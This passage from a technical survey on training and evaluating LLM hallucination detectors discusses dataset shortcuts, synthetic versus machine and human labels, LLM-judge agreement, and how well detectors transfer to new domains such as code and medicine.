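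*RAGognizer* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.92 for LettuceDetect on the same task. The difference is good evidence that LettuceDetect uses the source, but it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from doing so, because a large encoder trained on answers alone would pick up more cues than a count of words and word pairs and might score well above 0.73.

*PARALLAX* (2026) attributes a detector's success to the way the benchmark was built if the detector scores about the same as a baseline that sees only the answer's text. That goes a little too far, because two detectors can have the same AUC and still catch different errors. But if a detector does no better than the baseline, its score is no evidence that it checks the source.

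In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa as a text classifier on HaluEval, a dataset in which ChatGPT was instructed to write wrong answers. They then tested it on examples with the sources removed.

| HaluEval task | F1 with the source | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
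| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Chundru and Biswas conclude that the classifier compares answers with their sources. The results on summaries support this, since flagging every summary would already score 0.67. The question-answering result is evidence against it, because the classifier hardly needed the source.

They suggest that the wrong answers contain implausible names and numbers, which a classifier could spot from the question alone. Volodichev and colleagues found a simpler explanation. In HaluEval, the faithful answers are mostly short names and the hallucinated ones are long sentences, so word count alone separates them with an AUC of 0.97. This difference in length may also help explain the near-perfect F1 of 0.996 that Chen and colleagues report for a fine-tuned classifier on HaluEval.

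If the source is removed only at test time, the classifier's score may also fall because it has never seen an input in that format. Training a second classifier without sources avoids this problem and shows how accurate a classifier can be using only cues in the answer.

### Removing the shortcuts

Balancing the data can remove a known cue. Volodichev and colleagues kept equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every length. The AUC from counting words fell from 0.97 to 0.50, but only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers were left. Balancing works only on cues that someone has thought of. In the larger collection that includes these answers, the classifier that saw only words and word pairs still had an AUC of 0.66 after balancing, down from 0.84.

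Scoring each generator's answers separately prevents a classifier from improving its score by recognising which generator wrote an answer. The main results used for the table at the start of this section are split by task but not by generator. Separate scores would be imprecise for strong generators. GPT-4 has only 42 hallucinated answers in the test set, so if a classifier caught 30 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

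Looking at each model's results separately can also expose a mistaken explanation. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) scored answers by how closely their sentences resemble the retrieved passages. Hallucinated answers scored lower than faithful ones for the Llama models, as expected, but higher for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral. The pooled AUC was 0.556, and it rose to 0.669 when Shen reversed the scores for the GPT and Mistral answers. Shen takes this as a sign that opposite signals had cancelled each other out.

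The AUCs within each group don't fit this explanation. They were 0.524 for the Llama models and 0.509 for the others, both close to chance, so reversing one group's scores can't make either group much easier to classify. But it can push all of one group's scores below the other's. Ranking every Llama answer above every GPT or Mistral answer would alone give an AUC of about 0.65, by Niu and colleagues' counts. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from telling the generators apart.

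Paired examples control for the task, the generator and the style. A developer could take a faithful overview that offers "takeout", change it to "takeout and delivery", and check whether the classifier gives the edited version a higher hallucination score. The two versions differ by only two words, so the classifier can't tell them apart by recognising Mistral's style or the JSON prompt, and guessing would be right half the time. However, the edits can introduce new cues if they sound clumsy or always make the answer longer.

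Editing the source avoids that problem. The developer keeps the answer "takeout and delivery" and pairs it with two versions of the business record, one that lists delivery, which makes the answer faithful, and one that doesn't, which makes it hallucinated. A classifier that uses only the answer must give both pairs the same score, so it can't separate them by the answer's style.

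## Can machine-made examples and labels replace human ones?

A classifier needs hallucinated answers in its training data, but to find natural ones, people must also read many truthful answers. A developer can avoid most of that work by having a program or a language model write wrong answers on purpose, since these are already known to be hallucinated. A developer can also collect ordinary answers and have a strong language model label them.

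### Why truthful examples are not enough

If a developer has only truthful answers, every label is 0 and the loss for each answer simplifies to −log(1 − s). A classifier can then bring the loss close to zero by giving every answer a score s near 0, which means it never flags anything.

A cleverer training method can't fully solve this problem, as Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They consider a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. The detector can look up which statements are true in each world, but not which world is the actual one, K. At each step it receives one statement that is true in K. The statements can come in any order, even the least helpful one, but every true statement must eventually appear. The detector can also check whether a given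 statement belongs to G, the set of statements the generator can produce. It then judges whether the generator can produce only true statements (G ⊆ K) or hallucinates (G ⊄ K). The detector succeeds if, from some step onwards, its verdict is always right.

A small example shows why this can fail. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1 only the first statement is true, in world 2 only the first two are, and so on, and in one further world all of them are true. The generator can produce every statement. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly until it reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because the actual world could be world 1, where the generator hallucinates. The adversary then does the same with statement 2, then statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so the actual world is the one in which all of them are true.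 The detector therefore never stops raising false alarms, even though the generator never hallucinates.

In general, a detector given only true statements can succeed exactly when those statements are enough to identify the actual world, K. Once it has identified K, it can check the statements in G one by one for any that are not in K. To show the converse, Karbasi and colleagues run a working detector on each candidate world as if that world were the generator's output. They discard any world that lacks a statement already shown and any that the detector flags as containing falsehoods. After enough examples, the first remaining world is K. In 1980, Dana Angluin established the condition under which examples alone can identify K, and few collections of worlds meet it.

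The paper's own example meets this condition, although Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists for that example. The true statements in world i are the multiples of i. The number i must eventually appear, and from then on the smallest number shown identifies the world. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

Labelled errors remove the difficulty. Suppose that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that is in G. If the actual world is world 5, statement 6 will eventually appear with the label "false", and the detector will be right from then on. If every statement is true, it never reports a hallucination. The same procedure works for every countable collection of worlds.

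The theorem's detector is little more than a growing list of known falsehoods, which limits how far the result applies to real systems. A trained classifier learns from a tiny, noisy sample of statements and has to generalise to new ones. It also judges single answers, while the theorem's detector only decides whether the generator ever produces a falsehood. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. They conclude that expert feedback is essential, but their proof requires only correct labels, so it also holds if a program writes the false statements.

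### Errors made on purpose

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) used such a program in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* to train a classifier called FactCC. The program took a sentence from a news article, which the article supports by construction. To make more faithful examples, it translated the sentence into another language and back. To make unfaithful ones, it applied simple edits:

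| Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Number swap | a $12.6 million lien | a $3.45 million lien |
| Name swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

This produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them unfaithful, which Kryściński and colleagues used to train the encoder BERT. They labelled 503 sentences from real summarisation systems and tested the trained classifier, FactCC, on them. Its balanced accuracy was 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful sentences that a classifier accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing gives 50%. BERT reached only 52% when trained on a large human-made dataset for either NLI or fact-checking. Machine-made examples from the right kind of text were therefore more useful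 than human-made examples from a different task.

But FactCC's F1 was only 0.51. Most of its mistakes involved errors of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to turn into an editing rule. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a 2021 survey, also notes that rules can't imitate every kind of error. Some of the edits are too easy to detect. For example, a reader can see that "coach Bordeaux" is odd without reading the article. The method was also better suited to the summarisers of 2019, which mostly reworded single sentences, than to models that combine facts from a whole document.

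A language model can write more varied errors. For *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question, each under different instructions, and then chose the more plausible one. For example, if the correct answer was U.S. Highway 60, a plausible wrong answer was U.S. Highway 70. The method produced 30,000 hallucinated examples for question answering, dialogue and summaries.

### Why classifiers do so well on these errors

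In 2026, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets. F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval's question-answering part, which contains induced errors. On the two datasets of natural errors, it was 67.1% for RAGTruth's question-answering part and 66.3% for TRIVIA+. Each copy was tested on the dataset it was trained on, so these scores don't show how well a classifier trained on induced errors detects natural ones.

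Part of the gap arises because the share of hallucinated answers differs between datasets. It is half in HaluEval but, judging by the published scores, only about 18% in the RAGTruth test set and 35% in TRIVIA+. The adjusted columns below again correct for this by assuming that half the answers in every dataset are hallucinated. The LLM judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained for the task.

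| Dataset | Errors | Classifier, reported | Classifier, adjusted | LLM judge, reported | LLM judge, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Induced | 99.6 | 99.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| RAGTruth questions | Natural | 67.1 | 78 | 61.7 | 83 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 66.3 | 75 | 69.4 | 78 |

The adjustment removes between a quarter and a third of the classifier's gap and most of the judge's. The judge's result suggests that HaluEval's errors are not much easier to find by comparing the answer with the source. The classifier's near-perfect score must then come mainly from something it learned from HaluEval's training data that the judge had not learned. The difference in length between HaluEval's truthful and hallucinated answers is an obvious candidate. Chen and colleagues also plotted how an encoder represents the answers. In the plot, HaluEval's hallucinated answers form a separate group,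 while the natural ones in the other two datasets are mixed in with the truthful answers.

The labels differ too. HaluEval labels an answer "hallucinated" if the model that wrote it was instructed to be wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may fail to follow this instruction and write something true. A classifier that recognises the style of these answers would still be marked correct for flagging the true one. In the natural datasets, errors that human annotators miss also lower the classifier's score, because it is marked wrong for catching them.

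### Removing the evidence instead of changing the claim

The training data for *MiniCheck* (2024) avoid many of these cues because the claims stay as they are and the source loses the evidence for them. Language models wrote the data in several steps. Take an invented claim, "The museum opened in 1990 and is free on Sundays". GPT-3.5 splits it into two facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that support it only when combined:

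- The museum opened two years after the town hall. The town hall opened in 1988.
- Entry is free on market day. The market takes place on Sundays.

GPT-4 then writes a document containing all four sentences in its own words. To make an unfaithful example, it writes another document that leaves out one of them, such as the town hall's opening date. A separate check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information doesn't support the fact. Pairing both documents with each part of the claim gives six training examples:

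| Claim | Full document | Document without the town hall's date |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1990 | Supported | Unsupported |
| The museum is free on Sundays | Supported | Supported |
| Both | Supported | Unsupported |

The claim about 1990 and the shorter document each appear with both labels, so a classifier has to compare claim and document. It also has to check every fact in the claim, because one unsupported fact is enough to change the label.

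Documents written this way may not resemble real ones, so a second method starts from documents that people wrote. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, and a program deletes the section's sentences one at a time. An automatic check then determines which parts of the summary the remaining sentences still support. The two methods together produced 14,000 examples. A classifier learns more from these about missing evidence than about contradiction, but the researchers also added 21,000 examples from ANLI, a human-written NLI dataset that includes contradictions.

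The resulting classifiers were tested on ten datasets with human labels. Nearly all the claims were ordinary model outputs, without deliberately inserted errors.

| Model | Training data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 770 million weights | 163,000 ANLI examples | 61.4 |
| AlignScore, 355 million weights | 4.7 million examples from earlier datasets | 70.4 |
| AlignScore, trained further | The same, plus the 14,000 synthetic examples | 72.7 |
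| MiniCheck, 770 million weights | 14,000 synthetic and 21,000 ANLI examples | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | No special training | 75.3 |

The two AlignScore rows show the effect of the synthetic data most clearly, as adding a very small amount raised the score by 2.3 points. The gap between Flan-T5 and MiniCheck is much larger, at 13.3 points, but they also used different parts of ANLI. MiniCheck scored close to GPT-4, which had helped write its training data, though newer judges are stronger than that version of GPT-4. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. MiniCheck scored 86% on one but only 59% on ExpertQA, where GPT-4 did no better.

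### Ninety thousand edited answers

To vary the training data for HAD, Xu and colleagues defined 11 types of error, including contradicting the source, inventing a person and ignoring the requested format. They gave GPT-4o a correct output, the definition of one error type and three examples, and had it insert an error of that type. In one case, the task was to name three pre-trained language models, and the edited answer listed BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF, which is a formula for weighting words. GPT-4o also checked the edits against written criteria and accepted 82% of them, leaving about 90,000.

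People were less satisfied with such edits. When two annotators reviewed 1,240 examples for the test set, only 66% passed. If the training examples are no better, about a third of them fail at least one criterion, though some of these may still contain an error, but of the wrong type. Filtering the examples with GPT-4o made little difference. A model trained on unfiltered examples scored 75.7% at naming the error type, compared with 76.3% with filtering.

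The next table compares GPT-4o with the version of HAD that only decides whether an answer contains a hallucination. The figures are accuracy, except those for FaithBench, which are balanced accuracy. FaithBench is a human-labelled set of summaries by recent models.

| Test | Errors | HAD | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAD's own test set | Induced | 87.8 | 63.1 |
| HaluEval, questions | Induced | 92.4 | 86.3 |
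| HaluEval, dialogue | Induced | 82.2 | 73.6 |
| HaluEval, summaries | Induced | 84.6 | 71.4 |
| HaluEval, general requests | Natural | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| FaithBench | Natural | 57.7 | 56.3 |

HAD beats GPT-4o by 6 to 25 points on induced errors, but this lead doesn't carry over to natural errors, where HAD is about 5 points worse in one test and about 1 point better in the other. Three other versions of HAD scored between 45% and 55% on FaithBench, where guessing gives 50%. FaithBench is hard for every detector in the comparison, so these scores don't prove that HAD learned nothing useful.

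Xu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors can't capture the full variety of natural ones. Each of their training examples also contains only one wrong span, while a real answer may contain several errors of different types.

### Natural answers with machine labels

Labelling ordinary answers with a strong model keeps the errors natural. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) does this for 100,000 examples from 12 datasets covering medicine, law, finance, customer support and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote most of the answers. The prompt didn't tell them to stick to the source, because the researchers wanted a mixture of faithful and unfaithful answers. GPT-4 then listed the sentences in each answer that the source supported. An answer counted as hallucinated if any of its sentences was missing from that list.

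To check these labels, Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human annotators on DelucionQA, a set of questions about a car manual. GPT-4's labels matched the human ones on 93% of answers. But if only 10% of the answers were hallucinated, labelling every answer faithful would give 90% agreement.

"Hallucinated" labels are also less reliable when hallucinations are rare. GPT-4 marked only about 1% of the answers about legal contracts as hallucinated. If it wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the faithful answers, about half of those labels would be wrong. The test set for contracts has 508 answers, so it contains only about five hallucinated ones.

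Friel and colleagues trained the encoder DeBERTa on labels from GPT-4. Its AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.87 across the 12 datasets, compared with 0.51 to 0.65 for GPT-3.5 as a judge. But GPT-4 also supplied the test labels, so the scores measure how well DeBERTa imitates GPT-4, including any mistakes GPT-4 makes consistently.

Luna also learned from GPT-4's labels. It scored lower than LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, but only LettuceDetect had trained on RAGTruth, so the gap doesn't show that human labels are better. Xu and colleagues compared HAD with a detector from ANAH-v2, a 2024 project to scale up automatic annotation. The ANAH-v2 detector reached 81% accuracy on HaluEval's questions but 51% balanced accuracy on FaithBench.

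Machine labels can still be good enough for training. In the TRIVIA+ experiments described earlier, they cost a classifier only two points of F1.

### An audit of automatic labels

Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki tested whether automatic labels measure what researchers intend. They took 300 questions from three quiz datasets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and collected answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, comparing each with the dataset's short reference answer and consulting other sources if necessary. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them.

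Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. Under one prompt, they judged whether an answer was faithful to the reference, and under another, whether it was factually correct, even if it included details missing from the reference.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. GPT-5.4's labels for Mistral's answers show why this correction matters. The annotator marked 153 of the 300 answers as hallucinated. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 297, including all 153 of the annotator's. The two agreed on 156 answers, or 52%. But a judge that marked 99% of answers at random would agree with the annotator on 0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.01, or 51%, of them:

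κ = (0.52 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.02

With the factual-correctness prompt, they agreed on 81% of the same answers, and kappa rose to 0.62. The table gives the lowest and highest kappa across the three generators.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
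| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

Agreement between the two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). The best judges come close to this level with the right prompt, although GPT-5.4 is still well below it on Mistral's answers.

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged nearly every correct answer that included more information than the reference, while Claude Opus 4.7 apparently let most of these pass. Both were leading models, so a developer can't assume that a stronger model will apply the intended definition. Unlike GPT-5.4, Llama-3-8B flagged too few answers, missing 117 of the 153 hallucinated Mistral answers with the factual-correctness prompt.

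Two further experiments support the explanation that correct extra details caused the false alarms. When Valjakka and colleagues varied the length and structure of GPT-5-mini's prompts separately from the definition, only the definition made a clear difference. They also removed the extra details from some answers, which cut the false-alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt from 53% to 23%.

The team also tested three methods that don't use a judge. ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, had a kappa of 0.35 to 0.47, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, had 0.32 to 0.49. A large NLI model, used to check whether the reference supports the answer, had only 0.03 to 0.05. It flagged almost everything, because a reference of one or two words rarely supports a full sentence. This result is weak evidence about how NLI models perform in RAG, where the source is a whole passage.

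ROUGE-L's threshold creates a further problem. Valjakka and colleagues cite several detector studies that count an answer as correct only if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3 or 0.5. In the audit, the thresholds that agreed best with the annotator were between 0.03 and 0.07. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine". One of the answer's 11 words matches, so precision is 1/11, recall is 1 and the score is 0.17. This correct answer would count as a hallucination under both published thresholds. The answers in those studies may have been shorter, which would make the problem smaller.

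Machine-made labels are still in use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, trained a detector on true and false answers that language models were prompted to write. The detector uses a model's internal activations rather than its text, and it beat the best competing method by 6.55%. But in the main test, an answer counted as truthful only if its similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.5, so some of the "hallucinations" may have been correct answers with extra details.

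The audit covers only short English questions and three small generators, and its main labels come from one person. It also counts errors only against factual correctness. In RAG, the goal is usually faithfulness to the retrieved text, so developers want a judge to flag unsupported details even if they are true.

Valjakka and colleagues didn't train a classifier on any of the labels, but one trained on GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels for Mistral would have only three truthful examples in 300 and would learn to flag everything. With the other prompt, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the annotator on 11% to 19% of answers, depending on the generator. As on TRIVIA+, that many wrong labels would probably do less harm in training than in a test set.

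### Combining machine-made and human data

One compromise is to train first on plenty of synthetic data, then on a small set of human-labelled natural answers. None of the projects above did exactly this, but Xu and colleagues propose adding a limited number of natural errors as a next step for HAD.

The closest results are encouraging but modest. *MiniCheck* combined synthetic examples with human-written natural language inference (NLI) pairs rather than labelled model outputs. *Hallucination Self-Play* used human labels first and machine-made errors second, and gained only about one point of F1, which could be due to chance.

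A small human-labelled set can also help without any further training. Kryściński and colleagues used 931 labelled sentences to decide which saved copy of FactCC to keep. Another use is to correct the threshold. HAD's training data contain two hallucinated answers for every truthful one. Suppose that a classifier learns from data in this proportion and its scores are accurate probabilities there. If only 18% of answers are hallucinated in use, and nothing else changes, the odds behind each score shrink by a factor of:

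(0.18 / 0.82) / (2 / 1) = 0.11

A score of 0.5 then means there is only about a 10% chance that the answer is hallucinated, so at the default threshold the classifier would flag many answers that are probably truthful. A developer who labels a few hundred natural answers can estimate the real share of hallucinations and choose a better threshold.

Those answers can't then serve as an independent test, so the developer needs a second set. At the $2.50 per answer assumed earlier, 300 labelled answers would cost $750. If 18% were hallucinated, the set would contain about 54 hallucinations. If the classifier caught 70% of these, its true recall could plausibly be between about 57% and 80%. With that precision, the developer could spot a detector that has learned to recognise only induced errors, but couldn't choose between two good detectors.

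## Does it still work on new subjects, tasks and languages?

A developer may train a classifier on news summaries and business overviews, then need it for a bank's chatbot. Zimmerman and colleagues give an invented example in which a bank's help article puts a typical 30-year mortgage rate at 5.5%, and the chatbot tells a customer who wants a car loan to expect rates "as low as 5.5%". As in the ultrasound answer, the number is in the source but refers to something else. A classifier that learned to compare answers with sources should catch this error, but one that learned which phrases are often wrong in restaurant descriptions has no basis for detecting it.

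To find out whether a classifier still works on new material, a developer can train it on one dataset and test it on another without further training. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as training a detector on one domain and having it work in several related ones. The usual test, on new answers from the training dataset, is the special case where the training domain is the only test domain.

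### Why a score falls

A detector may score lower on new text because the subject, the length of the source or the typical errors differ from anything in the training data.

A classifier's test score also changes when the rate of hallucination changes, even if the classifier works exactly as well as before. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) moved a detector between RAGTruth and the English part of PsiloQA, Rykov and colleagues' question dataset. The detector scores each word from 33 measurements of the text, such as whether the word occurs in the source and whether an NLI model finds the sentence supported. Hallucinated words make up 5.6% of RAGTruth and 53% of PsiloQA.

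| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | F1 | F1 from flagging every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | RAGTruth | 0.840 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| RAGTruth | PsiloQA | 0.634 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| PsiloQA | RAGTruth | 0.744 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth ranks words much less accurately on PsiloQA than on RAGTruth, as measured by AUC. Its F1 is far higher on PsiloQA, but only slightly above that of a program that flags every word. Itkin concludes from the two transfer results that densely labelled data matter more than a large number of examples, since PsiloQA has fewer answers but more hallucinated words. However, the two results come from different test sets, and PsiloQA may be harder.

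A third possibility is a new definition of hallucination. *CORTEX* (2026) contrasts RAGTruth with HalluRAG, another set of answers based on retrieved passages. GPT-4o labelled HalluRAG, marking whole sentences rather than exact words, and some of the dataset's prompts contained only passages irrelevant to the question. A classifier trained on RAGTruth might mark only the two wrong words in a 20-word HalluRAG sentence. If the score counts words, the classifier's recall is 10% because the label covers all 20 words, even though it found the error.

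AUC and balanced accuracy remove most of the effect of a different hallucination rate in the new dataset. To measure the effect of a different definition of hallucination, researchers can relabel a sample of the new answers under the old definition. They can also test both datasets with an LLM judge that has no special training on either. If the judge's score drops as much as the classifier's, the new dataset is probably harder for every detector.

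### Eighteen sources, one set of detectors

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 6,500 examples, half of them hallucinated, from 18 public datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three trained classifiers and of Quotient Detections, an LLM judge that the researchers' company sells.

| Source of the examples | MiniCheck 7B | Lynx 8B | HHEM-2.1 | Quotient |
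|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, pairs of short sentences | 88.0 | 69.9 | 83.3 | 88.5 |
| RTE, short texts | 96.6 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 90.0 |
| PubMedQA, medical questions | 57.2 | 92.8 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| DROP, questions about numbers, dates and names | 76.6 | 87.8 | 47.8 | 80.6 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 81.4 | 81.4 | 69.0 | 87.6 |
| Summaries of medical papers | 58.2 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 62.9 |
| Summaries of government reports | 50.9 | 94.3 | 91.5 | 59.7 |
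| All 18 sources | 80.8 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 82.1 |

MiniCheck and Lynx have the same overall accuracy but do well on different datasets. MiniCheck scores 97% on RTE but does little better than guessing on the medical questions in PubMedQA, where Lynx scores 93%. Emery and colleagues suspect that some detectors had trained on the datasets where they did best. If Lynx trained on PubMedQA, its 93% is not evidence that it works on new subjects.

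The results on long summaries depend a lot on how Emery and colleagues built the examples. To make a hallucinated summary, they paired a real summary with an unrelated document. A detector that reads the whole summary at once can detect that the subject is wrong without checking any details. MiniCheck checks each sentence separately and flags the summary if any sentence lacks support. It caught almost all the mismatched summaries, so its accuracy of 51% on government reports means it also flagged nearly all the faithful ones. The researchers had made the faithful examples harder by adding ten irrelevant passages to each source. They added none to the hallucinated examples, and a classifier could also use that difference as a cue.

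Summaries in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries with human labels, are usually right except for one detail. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a commercial model they call Reader A on this set. It checked each summary as a whole and caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, splits each summary into parts and uses up to three models. It caught 33 and wrongly rejected only a few more supported summaries than Reader A did. Checking sentence by sentence is therefore useful for finding a single wrong detail in a long text, and a detector that does well on mismatched summaries may be poor at finding such details.

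### LLM-AggreFact: the dataset matters more than the detector

AggreFact-CNN is one of 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 test claims, each with a source document and a human label. The next table gives the balanced accuracy of two models, in percent. Nimble-v4-max had the highest average on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026, apart from GauntletScore. It is a "decision model", which outputs a probability for each possible answer to a question instead of prose. Qwen3-32B is an older general language model whose scores come from *HalluGuard* (2025).

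| Dataset | Claims | Nimble-v4-max | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 16,371 | 90.5 | 85.9 |
| REVEAL | 1,710 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| LFQA | 1,911 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| WiCE | 358 | 87.1 | 80.6 |
| TofuEval, council meetings | 772 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,566 | 80.2 | 77.9 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 558 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| ClaimVerify | 1,088 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| TofuEval, media interviews | 726 | 73.3 | 72.0 |
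| AggreFact-CNN | 558 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| ExpertQA | 3,702 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Average | | 79.5 | 77.6 |

Each model's scores vary by about 30 points across datasets, but the two models never differ by more than 7 points on the same dataset. These figures suggest that almost any detector would show a similar gap between datasets, so a classifier's scoring 90% on RAGTruth and 60% on ExpertQA would not by itself show that its training data was to blame.

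MiniCheck reached 59% in 2024 on ExpertQA, a dataset of questions that specialists wrote, and much stronger models have gained only a point or two since. Because such different detectors all stop at about 60%, the limit is probably the labels, or a rule for what counts as support that the detectors don't follow, rather than the specialist subjects.

The same threshold also produces different error rates on different datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, Reader A wrongly rejected 7% of the supported claims in RAGTruth and 30% of those in ExpertQA. It caught 79% of the unsupported claims in RAGTruth but 37% in AggreFact-CNN. A developer who chose this threshold using RAGTruth would get far more false alarms on ExpertQA and miss far more errors on AggreFact-CNN.

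The labels are public, so any of these models could have been trained on them. The leaderboard therefore gives only an upper limit on how well detectors work on unfamiliar data.

### A RAGTruth classifier on computer code

LettuceDetect-large was trained only on RAGTruth, so it gives a cleaner test of transfer. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, 2026) tested it on answers from coding agents, where the source includes program code and tool output. Its span-level F1 was 17%, compared with 59% on RAGTruth. But the best LLM judge reached only 22%, so most of the drop can't be due to LettuceDetect's narrow training. Either these errors are hard to find, or the labels follow a rule about which words to mark that a detector can learn only from examples.

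Kovács trained a new detector on code, tool output and documents, and it scored 60% on the same answers. Its response-level F1 on RAGTruth was 81.8%, slightly above LettuceDetect-large's 79.2%. The wider training data therefore didn't make it less accurate on ordinary documents, although it is also a larger model, with 2 billion weights.

There is less evidence for medicine, law and finance, where operators would most like such tests. Neither *HalluMix* nor the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard isolates a classifier trained only on RAGTruth. Chen and colleagues leave training on one dataset and testing on another to future work, and suggest TRIVIA+, which includes medical documents, and RAGTruth as a possible pair.

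### Detectors that read activations

Researchers have tested transfer more often for detectors that read a generator's internal activations. In the table, "home" means a test on the training dataset or domain, and "away" means a test on a different one. Ridder and Schilling balanced their data, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Study | Training → away test | Measure | Home | Away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
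| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth → SQuAD | AUC | 0.70–0.80 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset* | HalluRAG → RAGTruth | Accuracy | 60–75% | 50–57% |
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) | Each of six domains → the others | AUC | 0.78 | 0.56 |

In the opposite direction, from RAGTruth to HalluRAG, accuracy was 50% to 64%. The six domains in the last row include law and finance.

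The drop in the first row overstates how much ability the detectors lost. Much of their score on RAGTruth came from recognising its business overviews, a shortcut that isn't available in SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. When Dubanowska and colleagues moved detectors between the three tasks inside RAGTruth, most AUCs lay between 0.45 and 0.6. But the same detectors scored only 0.5 to 0.7 on the task they had trained on, so their scores had little room to fall before reaching chance, which is 0.5.

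HalluRAG's results reflect a new kind of task as well as new text. Ridder and Schilling asked each question twice, once with the right Wikipedia passage in the prompt and once with an unrelated one. With an unrelated passage, the correct response is to say that the answer isn't there, so a detector mainly has to distinguish refusals from attempted answers. Detectors trained only on these cases were 82% to 100% accurate on them. Detectors trained only on questions with the right passage did no better than guessing on the full test set. RAGTruth doesn't separate questions this way, so a detector trained on it may never have learned how much a refusal matters in HalluRAG.

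Some other activation-based detectors transfer better. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a detector trained on RAGTruth did clearly better on AggreFact and TofuEval than the language model did when asked to judge its own answer step by step. Detectors trained on AggreFact or TofuEval transferred less well. The paper attributes this to RAGTruth covering several tasks, while the other two cover only one each. *RAGognizer* reports good transfer to two other datasets when the language model is trained together with the detector, instead of being left unchanged while a separate probe is trained on its activations.

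Deng and colleagues look for a signal that doesn't depend on the subject. After the model answers, they simulate further turns of the conversation and measure how sharply the model's uncertainty jumps. In all the domains they tried, it jumped more after hallucinated answers than after correct ones. A detector based on the size of these jumps beat other methods designed to transfer across domains. However, the extra turns take time, and the method needs the model's uncertainty as well as its text.

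### Should text classifiers transfer better?

There is good reason to expect text classifiers to work on new subjects, tasks and languages. Whether a source supports a claim depends on the relation between two texts, and that relation is much the same for mortgages as for ultrasound scans. A text classifier receives both texts and can learn to compare them. A probe receives the generator's activations, which also encode the subject, the task and the prompt format, and it may learn to use any of these.

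The argument holds only if the text classifier doesn't rely on shortcuts and can interpret the new text correctly. A classifier may compare numbers well but still treat "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" as different conditions.

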